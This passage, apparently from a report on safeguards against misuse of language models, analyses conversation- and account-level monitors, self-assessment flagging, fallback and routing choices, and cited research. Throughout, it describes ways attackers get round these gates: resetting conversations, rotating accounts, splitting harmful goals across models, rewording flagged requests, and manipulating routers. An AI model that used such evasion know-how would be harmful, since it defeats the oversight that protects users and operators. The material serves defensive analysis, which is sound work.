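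Unfamiliar methods can't be the whole explanation. RECAST lowered the success rate by about 26 percentage points for both familiar methods (from 62.2% to 36.6%) and unfamiliar ones (from 80.8% to 55.3%). None of the attackers knew how RECAST worked or tried to keep its score low, so these figures don't show how it would perform against an attacker who did.

### The shape of a conversation

*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, looks for early signs that an attack will succeed. It converts each message into a point in a space with up to 4,096 dimensions, so a conversation becomes a path. It then measures the path's length, how direct it is, whether it loops back, and how its coordinates rise and fall over time. Simple classifiers use these measurements to predict whether the attack will succeed.

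An automated attacker used one escalation strategy in 7,525 conversations with four models, each lasting at most eight turns, and succeeded in 69.6% of them. The classifiers separated successful from failed attacks with an AUC of 0.99, but almost entirely by length, because failed attacks always ran for all eight turns while successful ones ended after 3.3 on average.

To remove this advantage, Ozmen and Majumdar used only the first six turns of conversations that had at least six. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns it was 0.61, while Llama Guard 4 was at chance. Any running total can benefit from length in the same way. Mishra and colleagues found that in one public collection, the number of turns alone perfectly separated gradual attacks from other conversations, because every gradual attack had three turns and every other conversation had one.

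The six-turn restriction also removed most of the successful attacks. Only about 640 of roughly 5,200 lasted that long, so the remaining signal is weak evidence about faster attacks.

All 7,525 conversations are attacks, so the classifiers only distinguish attacks that will succeed from attacks that will fail. The results don't show whether the classifiers could tell an attacker from an honest user, or how many honest users they would flag. The attacker adapted to the models' replies but had no information about the classifiers.

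## What catches a user who spreads attempts over many conversations or accounts?

A monitor that tracks a single conversation loses its evidence when the user starts a new one. In the earlier example of a running sum, a user whose turns each scored 0.2 set off an alarm at turn six. If that user opens a new conversation after every fifth turn, the sum resets to zero each time and the alarm never goes off. A monitor that rereads the transcript, such as TurnGate, can't see the turns from earlier conversations either. The user loses very little by starting over, because they can save the earlier answers on their own computer.

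Letting a model end a conversation has the same weakness. In August 2025, Anthropic let some Claude models end abusive conversations. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations*, users could immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and try again.

The operator has to keep a record for each account to connect the conversations. In *account-level monitoring*, the operator judges what one account has done across all its conversations. In *batch-level monitoring*, the operator searches the records of many accounts together, for example once a night.

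### The trail that a search leaves

Someone learning a gate's threshold sends many versions of one request, and the gate passes some and flags others. A monitor that only counts flags can miss this pattern. The slow search described earlier triggered only one flag, but a monitor that compares requests would find 30 near-copies. The hundreds of thousands of queries in the UK AI Security Institute's search would leave far more evidence.

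A user who splits a harmful goal over several conversations leaves a different trail, because the pieces needn't resemble each other and the gate may flag none of them. Honest users can also look like searchers. A virologist whose question gets flagged will probably reword it and try again. The first two rows of this table are the searches described earlier, and the last two are invented:

| Activity on one account | Requests | Flags | Near-copies of one request |
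|---|---|---|---|
| Halving search | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Slow search from below | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Goal split over six conversations | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Virologist rewording a blocked question | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Counting flags would make the virologist look more suspicious than two of the three attackers.

### Comparing queries to an image classifier

The idea of watching for near-copies comes from image classification. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) considered an online service that labels pictures. An attacker wants to make the classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. An attacker who can't see the classifier's weights can submit thousands of nearly identical pictures and learn from the labels.

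Their monitor saves every picture that an account submits for a limited time. It stores each one as 256 numbers, which a neural network computes so that similar-looking pictures get similar numbers. When a new picture arrives, the monitor finds the 50 most similar ones from the same account and calculates

d = (‖e − e₁‖ + … + ‖e − e₅₀‖) ÷ 50

where e stands for the new picture's numbers, e₁ to e₅₀ for those of the saved ones, and ‖e − e₁‖ for the distance between two pictures. If the average distance d is below a threshold, the monitor reports an attack. The operator can then clear the saved pictures and ban the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries. The random delay makes it harder for the attacker to work out which query gave them away.

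Chen, Carlini and Wagner ran two standard attacks against this monitor. One needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, while the other needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both triggered about one detection per 51 queries. The monitor needs 50 saved pictures before it can act, so it caught both attacks almost as soon as it could. The attacks still succeeded every time, because the researchers counted detections without stopping the attacker. With a ban at each detection, the attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts to alter one picture. At a hypothetical price of $5 per account, the cheaper attack would cost $1,440.

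The researchers also tried to hide the similarity between queries, but variants of the longer attack still triggered at least 100 detections on average. Later work found that such defences were not yet secure. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) attributes this partly to detectors that rely on similarity alone.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that the monitor would wrongly report 0.1% of ordinary pictures. If the errors are independent, someone who submits 1,000 unrelated pictures would have about a 63% chance of being wrongly reported at least once. The researchers acknowledge that a real service may need a rate below 0.1%.

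Similarity is harder to interpret in text. A company's program might send the same instructions thousands of times a day with a different customer's details each time, and a monitor that only measured the distance between requests would flag them as a search. An operator could instead look for near-copies that score close to the threshold and get mixed results, but the virologist's requests would also fit that description.

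### Keeping the most suspicious requests

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) developed an account-level monitor for decomposition. They cite a real case of people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and asked a model for help with cover letters and interview questions. Each request was ordinary, so the provider had to look across many of them to find the fraud.

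To test the monitor, the researchers needed questions that a user would have a reason to split. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing multiple-choice questions to make them more dangerous, then kept only those that Claude refused, weak models got wrong, and several strong models answered the same way. This left 50 biology questions out of about 4,800 candidates. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all the others. When a weak model split the questions into harmless-looking parts and combined GPT-5's answers, it got 50.6% right. The weak model alone did about as well as random guessing.

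When Llama Guard 3 checked one request at a time, it could barely distinguish parts of these questions from parts of similar questions that models normally answer (AUC 0.60). Training it on examples of the same attack raised the AUC to 0.76.

The account-level monitor uses the trained Llama Guard to score every request and keeps the 30 highest-scoring ones from the account's whole history. With each new request, a language model reads this list and judges whether the user is harmful. If so, the service denies all further requests from that account.

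Keeping the highest-scoring requests works better than keeping the latest ones. Suppose a user sends 12 suspicious requests and then 200 harmless ones. A monitor that reads the last 100 requests finds nothing, but a list of the top 30 still contains all 12 if the harmless ones scored lower. Here the AUC measures how well each monitor ranks requests or accounts:

| Model that judges | One request at a time | Account's most suspicious requests |
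|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, after training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained much more from the list, probably because it can reason better about how the requests fit together. Brown and colleagues found that adding many harmless requests still increased false positives with every classifier. This is because even a low error rate produces many mistakes on a busy account. If 0.5% of 10,000 harmless requests score high by mistake, those 50 can fill the list and push out the 12 that matter.

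The researchers also simplified the test by simulating each user with 10 to 400 requests drawn at random, so a harmful user's requests didn't have to belong to a single plan. The monitor may therefore have learned to recognise people who ask many suspicious questions, which is easier than recognising a plan made of innocent questions.

### What no single provider can see

A user can also divide a task between companies. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that often complies. In one test, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The capable model wrote a secure program, and the weaker model added the flaw. GPT-4 then judged whether the program worked and contained the flaw, in 300 test cases:

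| Weaker model | Best result alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone. The gain from combining it with a weaker model depended heavily on which weaker model was used. Llama 2 13B was too weak to benefit much from the help, while Mistral 7B could already do part of the work alone.

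Jones and colleagues describe the user's full record after n − 1 steps as

τ = {(m₁, x₁, o₁), …, (mₙ₋₁, xₙ₋₁, oₙ₋₁)}

where each entry contains the model, the prompt and the output. A provider holds only the entries for its own models. In this test, Anthropic's record would contain a request for secure code and a secure program, and even a perfect account-level monitor should pass both. Providers could pool their records, but the weaker model may run on the user's own computer, where no provider keeps any.

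### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one method Anthropic has used since June to monitor accounts at scale. After each response, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. The user doesn't see any of this.

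The assessment takes little computation because the system reuses the model's stored calculations for the conversation instead of processing the text again. The Chinese news site Ifeng, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), puts the extra computation at less than 2%. It also reports that the system groups the flags by organisation every night, and that accounts with several high-priority flags within a day go to the safety team.

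Zhang and colleagues report that on Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% is therefore a share of the other classifier's flags, although Ifeng reports it as the share of potential violations caught. If that classifier finds only 80% of harmful conversations, self-assessment finds 78% of those, or about 62% of the total, plus any it catches that the classifier missed. At a 1% false-positive rate, most flags on ordinary traffic would probably be wrong, so reviewers need the priority levels.

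How well self-assessment works depends on the model. Ifeng reports that the smallest of four models found about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, at the same false-positive rate. When Anthropic left fraud or cyberattacks out of the training data, the share of violations found hardly fell. Self-assessment therefore seems to generalise better than TurnGate, which missed far more attacks when their subject was missing from its training data, although the two tests measure different things.

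However, Claude assesses a conversation it has just taken part in. If a user has convinced it that a dangerous request is legitimate, it may repeat that mistake in its assessment. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the system may miss harm, especially when users try to get round it. Grouping flags by organisation also can't reveal a plan if none of its conversations were flagged. Brown and colleagues' monitor has an advantage here because it keeps an account's highest-scoring requests even if they all passed.

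### Why Anthropic doesn't use it to block

Self-assessment does much worse as a gate. According to Ifeng, using it to block attacks in real time reduced the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because a block shows attackers which message triggered it and they can reword that message until it passes. Both figures, like any attack success rate, depend on how many attempts the attackers had.

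Anthropic therefore leaves the answer unchanged and the flag hidden. Like the hidden safeguard on Fable 5, this gives users no feedback to guide their search for a way past the gate. But wrongly flagged users still get the normal answer, whereas the Fable 5 safeguard secretly gave people worse ones. Business Today notes that Anthropic still relies on its other safeguards to stop harmful requests as they happen.

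Staying silent lets the user keep the answer. If Claude replies at noon and a reviewer reads the conversation the next morning, banning the account won't take the reply back. How much harm this allows depends on how long the user needs the model. Suppose reviewers have a 20% chance each day of discovering a harmful account. A fraud that needs 200 days of help will last five days on average before they find it. But someone who needs only one answer about a pathogen will still have it after reviewers find the account.

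Anthropic's reported successes are mostly of the first kind. According to Ifeng, Anthropic stopped a group in September that was using Claude to write scripts for large-scale romance and investment scams. Ifeng also describes an API customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, whom Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Stopping either operation would have been worthwhile even after many harmful requests.

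The threat of a ban can also discourage people from trying. If the answer is worth g to a user, the chance of getting caught is d and the resulting loss is L, trying is worthwhile only if

g > d × L

A user with an 80% chance of being caught and losing a $20 subscription faces an expected cost of $16, which won't deter anyone planning a serious crime. But a company whose product runs on the model could lose its whole business, and an identifiable person could face prosecution.

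Investigations can help against later attackers too. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In each case, the company disrupted the activity and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. In a separate analysis, Anthropic studied 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These disruptions and bans show that Anthropic regularly acts against accounts, but there is no count of the accounts that went unnoticed. The September report found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which could mean that their stronger safeguards worked or that some misuse escaped detection.

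Later review also needs a record. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that turned off both the blocking of harmful biology requests and the logging of flags. Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts and have Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent. It couldn't have done this if it had already deleted the transcripts. An attacker who knows how long an operator keeps records can wait until those of earlier requests have been deleted.

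### Making attempts more expensive

An operator can try to discourage searches by charging for refused requests. If each flag costs the user one cent, a search with 100,000 queries, half of them flagged, would cost $500 in flags alone. The halving search in the example would cost four cents, and the slow search from below only one. A fee therefore works mainly against searches that need many queries, and it encourages attackers to use methods that trigger fewer flags.

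Honest users would pay too. A developer who sends 100,000 harmless requests a month through a gate with a 4% false-positive rate would pay $40 for the gate's mistakes, almost as much as an attacker who triggered 5,000 flags. The operator would also earn money from those mistakes, so it would have less reason to reduce them.

Making accounts harder to open hinders attackers who need many of them. Brown and colleagues note that users can evade their monitor by rotating accounts. If six accounts each send one of the six requests that score 0.2, no account's record looks unusual. But each new account may need another phone number or payment card, and moving between accounts can create patterns that a batch-level monitor can detect. The researchers suggest that providers may want stronger identity or payment checks, and that the checks banks already carry out on their customers could help. A stolen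 identity or card would still get past such checks.

Verified access goes further by giving certain capabilities only to people whose identity and purpose the operator has checked. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 this way at launch. When an honest user and an attacker hold identical conversations, a monitor needs outside evidence to tell them apart, and verification provides it. If one applicant in 10,000 is malicious, and the check rejects 95% of malicious applicants and 20% of honest ones, only about one in 160,000 of those who pass is malicious. The honest people it rejects may include independent researchers and others without a well-known employer.

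A verified user can still misuse their access, and an attacker may try to get verified. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious actor could probably have obtained a job at one of its contractors, where a role testing the model's safety would have been enough to get access. A stolen verified account is also more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one if its gate is more permissive.

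### Shared accounts and honest users

A company may have thousands of employees behind one account. Suppose a service sends an account to reviewers after three high-priority flags in a day, and one in 10,000 harmless conversations gets such a flag by mistake. A person who has 20 harmless conversations a day will almost never reach three flags. A company account with 100,000 harmless conversations a day will get about ten, so it will be sent to reviewers nearly every day. The service can instead set the limit as a share of the account's conversations, but then one malicious employee among thousands of honest colleagues can go unnoticed.

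The company itself is better placed to tell them apart. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic opened a public test of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 23 November 2026. The system looks for patterns across many requests and creates a "Safety Case" with the category of harm and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The transcripts stay in storage the customer controls. The customer's security team reads them and reports back, while Anthropic receives only data about the monitoring.

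This arrangement keeps private conversations away from Anthropic's staff, and the customer's team can check whether a suspicious employee was doing assigned work. It works less well if the customer is the attacker, since Anthropic can't read the transcripts to check what the customer reports.

Individual users have no security team, and a review can have serious consequences for them. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*, citing The Verge, reports that Anthropic passed a customer's messages to the police in September 2026 and that she faces up to 15 years in prison under a Florida law on written threats. Business Today reports that self-assessment collects no additional data, but that Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for investigation. A wrongful flag can therefore lead Anthropic to keep a private conversation for longer and let a stranger read it without the user knowing.

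*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which concerns psychological harm in conversations with AI, recommends analysing only the model's replies, restricting access to the results and deleting them once they have served their purpose. It also warns against using such detections to judge individual users. An operator looking for malicious accounts has to judge individual users, so it can't follow that last recommendation, but it can still limit how long it keeps the data and who sees it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner stored numbers instead of pictures partly for this reason, though a reviewer deciding whether to ban someone needs to read the actual text.

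People who often discuss dangerous subjects for good reasons will be over-represented among the flagged accounts. The Next Web reports that when Anthropic searched its contractors' transcripts for harmful biology, Claude marked 1,197 as high risk, and 757 of those came from Anthropic's own teams. Those employees were probably doing their jobs, and a virologist outside the company might accumulate just as many flags. If each flag makes the service stricter with an account, early mistakes make later ones more likely. An operator can avoid this by counting only the flags that a reviewer has confirmed, but then someone has to read more of the virologist's conversations.

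## What should the system do once it has flagged a turn?

A service can refuse a flagged turn, hand it to a weaker model, answer only part of it, or ask the user a question before deciding. Each response gives something different to an honest user and to an attacker, and each reveals something about the gate:

| Response | An honest user gets | A malicious user gets | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
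| Refusal | Nothing, unless a reworded request passes | Nothing from this turn | That the gate flagged the turn |
| Fallback with a notice | A weaker answer | The weaker model's help, if that model agrees to help | The same as a refusal |
| Partial answer | The general part of the answer | The same part, which may be one piece of a larger plan | Which details the service holds back |
| Clarifying question | A delay, then perhaps the full answer | A chance to invent a good reason | Which facts about the user could change the decision |

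A partial answer reveals the least if the service doesn't announce it, because the user may not notice that anything is missing. But honest users then have the same problem as with Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

The gate can also trigger fallback partway through an answer. According to Anthropic's developer guide, if a developer's program displays Claude's answer as the model writes it, the user keeps the text so far and the fallback model continues from it. An attacker then has the start of the strong model's answer and can see roughly where the gate acted. If the program waits for the complete answer, the API leaves out the strong model's text and the fallback model starts over.

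A clarifying question works best when the request itself is ambiguous. It works less well for finding out who is asking, since a thief can claim to be a security teacher. Anthropic has verification programmes for defensive cybersecurity and the life sciences, which provide evidence beyond what a user types. Verified life sciences organisations get access to Anthropic's most capable models for internal research and development.

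### The expected harm of fallback

Suppose the strong model's help with a harmful request counts as 1 unit of harm, the weaker model's help counts as 0.2, and the gate misses 5% of harmful requests. If the service refuses everything it flags, only the missed requests do harm, and the average is 0.05 per harmful request. With fallback, the other 95% get the weaker model's help:

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24

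Falling back to a weaker model leaves almost five times as much harm as refusing, and a better gate does little to reduce that harm. If the gate missed only 1% of harmful requests, refusal would leave 0.01 and fallback about 0.21. Most of the harm left under fallback comes from the weaker model, so that model's own safeguards matter more than improving the gate. If those safeguards stopped 90% of the harmful requests the weaker model received, fallback with the original gate would leave about 0.07.

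The calculation also overstates the benefit of refusal if the attacker can use the weaker model anyway. Users of the Claude apps can pick Opus themselves and send it the blocked message. Refusing on Fable then delays the attacker by only a click, and the expected harm is still 0.24. Refusal reduces the expected harm to 0.05 only if the user has no access to the weaker model or that model refuses too.

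Refusal hurts honest users much more than fallback does. If 100 of a million requests are harmful and the false-positive rate is 4%, refusal leaves about 40,000 harmless requests unanswered. If the weaker answer is worth 0.8 of the strong one to an honest user, fallback saves about 32,000 units of value and adds 19 units of harm. Fallback is better unless a unit of harm is more than about 1,700 times as bad as a strong answer is valuable. Help with a phishing email may well fall below that ratio, but help with a pathogen could be far above it.

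The right response therefore depends on the subject and on how much the two models differ. Anthropic sets its safeguards separately for each model and policy category. Opus 5 passes higher-risk cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. It doesn't pass biology requests to another model, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology, so it passes dual-use biology requests to Opus 5. Both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block attempts to extract their internal reasoning and don't pass them to another model.

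Anthropic also charges for some refusals as a deterrent, much like the fee discussed in the previous section. It charges for refusals that come before any output if they concern biology, distillation or frontier model development, and charges separately for the fallback answer. Early refusals on cybersecurity are free. Anthropic says it charges in the categories where it measures few false positives, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards.

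### Staying on the weaker model

What happens on the next turn can matter more than the response to the flagged one. Suppose an attacker needs six equally useful answers, the strong model's answers count 1 each and the weaker model's 0.2, and the gate flags only the third turn:

| Response to the flag | Total help over six turns |
|---|---|
| Refuse and end the conversation | 2.0 |
| Fall back and stay on the weaker model | 2.8 |
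| Refuse, then continue with the strong model | 5.0 |
| Fall back for one turn only | 5.2 |

An attacker gains much less if the system stays on the weaker model after flagging a turn than if it refuses only that turn. TurnGate's basic version ends the conversation after a block, as in the first row, while the Claude apps stay on Opus by default.

But users of the Claude apps can switch back to Fable at any time. An attacker who switches back at turn four still gets 5.2 if the remaining turns pass. Switching also lets the attacker use the strong model for the harmless-looking pieces and the weaker one for the rest, the kind of combination that Jones and colleagues found more effective than either model alone.

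Anthropic tells users who switch back that editing the flagged request before retrying often helps. This is useful for an honest user who phrased something badly, but it can also remove the clearest sign of a harmful aim from the text the gate reads, unless the operator keeps the earlier version in the account's record.

Staying on the weaker model is therefore a default rather than a barrier. On the API, Anthropic describes sticky routing as best-effort and gives cost as the reason for it. A stricter rule would be hard on honest users. If the gate flagged someone by mistake on turn three of a 20-turn conversation, they would have to use the weaker model for 18 turns.

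### A monitor that can choose its response

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, trained a monitor called TrajSafe to choose among several responses. Before the main model replies, TrajSafe reads the conversation so far and the user's new message. It then either does nothing or gives the main model an instruction about how to reply. Unlike TurnGate, it can't read the pending reply, so it has to predict what the main model would reveal. It chooses from twelve actions in five groups:

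| Group | What the main model does |
|---|---|
| Engage | Answers normally, or adds a safety note |
| Probe | Asks what the user means, what role or permission they have, or where the conversation is heading |
| Shape | Answers in general terms, leaves out the dangerous part, or explains how a risk works instead of how to carry it out |
| Divert | Suggests a safer goal, refers the user to a specialist, or refuses one part and offers related help |
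| Hard refuse | Declines and briefly explains why |

The training used harmful and harmless scenarios, each with a plan of about four steps for a simulated user to follow. In the first stage, a three-billion-parameter model learned the format of the instructions from 100 scenarios. Guo and colleagues replaced many of the interventions in this data with random ones so that rare actions would appear as often as common ones.

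The second stage was reinforcement learning on another 500 scenarios. At each turn the monitor tried two different responses, and the training followed the resulting branches for up to five turns to see which ended better. The reward for a finished conversation was

R = 0.5 × (1 − h) + 0.5 × s

Here h is a safety classifier's harm score, from 0 to 1, and s is a score for restraint. In a harmless conversation, s is 1 if the monitor never intervenes and below 0.3 if it does. In a harmful conversation, s is 0 if the monitor never intervenes and 1 if it intervenes once or twice, and each further intervention lowers s by 0.3. When h is 0.1, a harmful conversation earns 0.95 if the monitor intervenes twice and 0.65 if it intervenes four times.

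This formula penalises a clarifying question to an honest user as heavily as a flat refusal, so it is little help in choosing an intervention for such a user. In harmful conversations, TrajSafe nevertheless came to divert and probe more often than it refused outright.

Guo and colleagues tested it on 132 harmful and 146 harmless scenarios that it hadn't seen in training. The table includes gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety classifier from OpenAI, which read the conversation up to the user's latest message and added a warning for the main model when it flagged something:

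| Main model | Monitor | Harmful conversations with a harmful reply | Harmless conversations with a needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 86.4% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-safeguard | 29.5% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TrajSafe | 9.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 42.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | gpt-oss-safeguard | 14.4% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | TrajSafe | 0.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 14.4% | 12.3% |
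| GPT-5-mini | gpt-oss-safeguard | 6.1% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | TrajSafe | 0.8% | 15.1% |

When TrajSafe was used with Qwen3-4B and GPT-5-mini, only one harmful conversation in 132 still produced a harmful reply. Needless refusals rose by one to four conversations out of 146, which could easily be due to chance. On scenarios from AgentHarm, a separate collection, TrajSafe cut the share of conversations with a harmful reply from 73.1% to 15.4% for Llama. It increased the average time per turn by 34%, compared with 90% for gpt-oss-safeguard.

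A monitor can block a harmful aim without ending the conversation. In one test of the monitor TrajSafe, a simulated parent asked how to secretly install spyware on a 16-year-old's phone, then asked about ordinary parental controls, and later returned to secret monitoring. TrajSafe intervened on the two requests for secret surveillance and let the main model answer the other three requests.

Counting refusals misses other burdens on honest users, such as unneeded questions and vague answers. TrajSafe intervened on about 5% of turns in harmless conversations, but on 12.9% of questions when Llama took MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For instance, it treated a medical exam question as a real consultation and had the model recommend a specialist. Even so, Llama's exam score fell only from 68.7% to 68.3%.

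The simulated users followed a written plan and didn't try to find weaknesses in the monitor. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may develop ways to evade it. An instruction also works only if the main model follows it, whereas a block doesn't depend on the main model. Guo and colleagues didn't test a version that could only pass or refuse, so their results don't show how much the softer responses contributed.

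### When the cheaper model is less safe

Some services save money by using a router that estimates how difficult each question is and sends the easier ones to a cheaper model. If the cheaper model is also more willing to answer harmful requests, attackers have a reason to manipulate the router.

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four routers that chose between GPT-4o and a cheaper model, Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of 250 harmful prompts, and Mixtral to 76%. Adding text in front of a prompt could change the router's choice. In the worst case, this raised the share of prompts that reached Mixtral from 50% to 96%, and the share that got a harmful answer from 43% to 73%. The same attack had almost no effect on another router.

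Falling back to a model like Mixtral could do more harm than having no gate. If the stronger model's help is worth 1 and Mixtral's is worth 0.2, and Mixtral complies 76% of the time, its expected harm is 0.15 per harmful request. The stronger model complies only 10.4% of the time, so its expected harm is 0.10. Fallback reduces harm in this example only if the weaker model's help is worth less than about 0.14. An operator therefore has to check how often the fallback model refuses as well as how capable it is.

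Zhang and colleagues propose RerouteGuard, a filter that checks requests before they reach the router. They trained a small text model to recognise whether two requests are of the same kind, both ordinary or both manipulated. The filter compares each new request with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most comparisons point to manipulation. The check takes about 0.009 seconds.

The filter caught nearly all the manipulated requests in tests on four sets of questions. Added text often works by making an easy question look difficult, so genuinely difficult questions are a good test of false positives. The filter would have wrongly blocked about 4% of the 11,421 difficult questions it was tested on.

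Attackers who knew the filter's score for each attempt and tried to keep it low never succeeded. Those with full access to the filter and a router's internals succeeded on 26% to 32% of requests, compared with 86% to 99% without the filter. However, the manipulated requests in the main tests came from the same three attack methods as the training data. These tests also used harmless questions that attackers tried to push towards the more expensive model, so they don't show how well the filter stops attackers from pushing harmful requests towards the less safe one.

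### Safety estimates that fail on new requests

An operator can also use a router that sends each request to the model that seems least likely to answer it harmfully. Researchers usually compare such a router with the best single model. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) points out that this comparison is misleading if the researchers use the test results to pick that model, because no operator has those results in advance.

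They measured the difference with published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests. They trained the router and chose a single model using some categories of request, then tested both on other categories. These are the shares of requests that got a harmful answer:

| Models available | Best single model, chosen with hindsight | Single model, chosen in advance | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
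| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

With all 44 models available, there was always at least one that gave no harmful answers in the new categories. But an operator couldn't have known which one, and the model that had looked safest beforehand gave harmful answers to 11.3% of the requests. When the test requests came from familiar categories, choosing in advance was only 0.3 to 3 percentage points worse than choosing with hindsight.

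The router looks worse than a single model chosen with hindsight and slightly better than one chosen in advance. Nearly all of that advantage came from settling on a different single model rather than from matching models to requests. The router had little basis for matching them because it predicted harm with an AUC of only 0.65 on new categories, compared with 0.86 on familiar ones.

For the same reason, a gate's miss rate of 5%, estimated from known attacks, may be too low for new ones. Anthropic reports that the classifier it added to Fable 5 in June blocks the technique described in the Amazon researchers' report in over 99% of cases, but that figure covers only one technique.

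The size of the problem varies a good deal. Bhatti and Vaddina examined seven safety datasets, and only three met the statistical test they had set in advance. The table counts an answer as harmful if either of two automated judges labelled it harmful. With one of those judges alone, the gap for 44 models was 1.2 points instead of 11.3. Picking the safest model also has a drawback for honest users, because the model with the fewest harmful answers refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate.

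Bhatti and Vaddina also estimated how much the choice of fallback model matters when an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In the system they considered, the first model continues if it mentions the hidden instructions, and otherwise a fallback model takes over. An attacker who tailored the wording to GPT-5.4 cut the share of runs in which that model mentioned the instructions from 22.6% to 3.0%. Yet the estimated harm fell by 4.9 to 10.6 percentage points, because one of the fallback models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted the new wordings. Without Claude among the fallback models, the same attack raised the estimated harm by 2.3 to 8.9 points. These estimates come from recombining recorded runs, not from a live system. The first models mentioned the instructions so rarely that the fallback handled 94% to 98% of the tasks.
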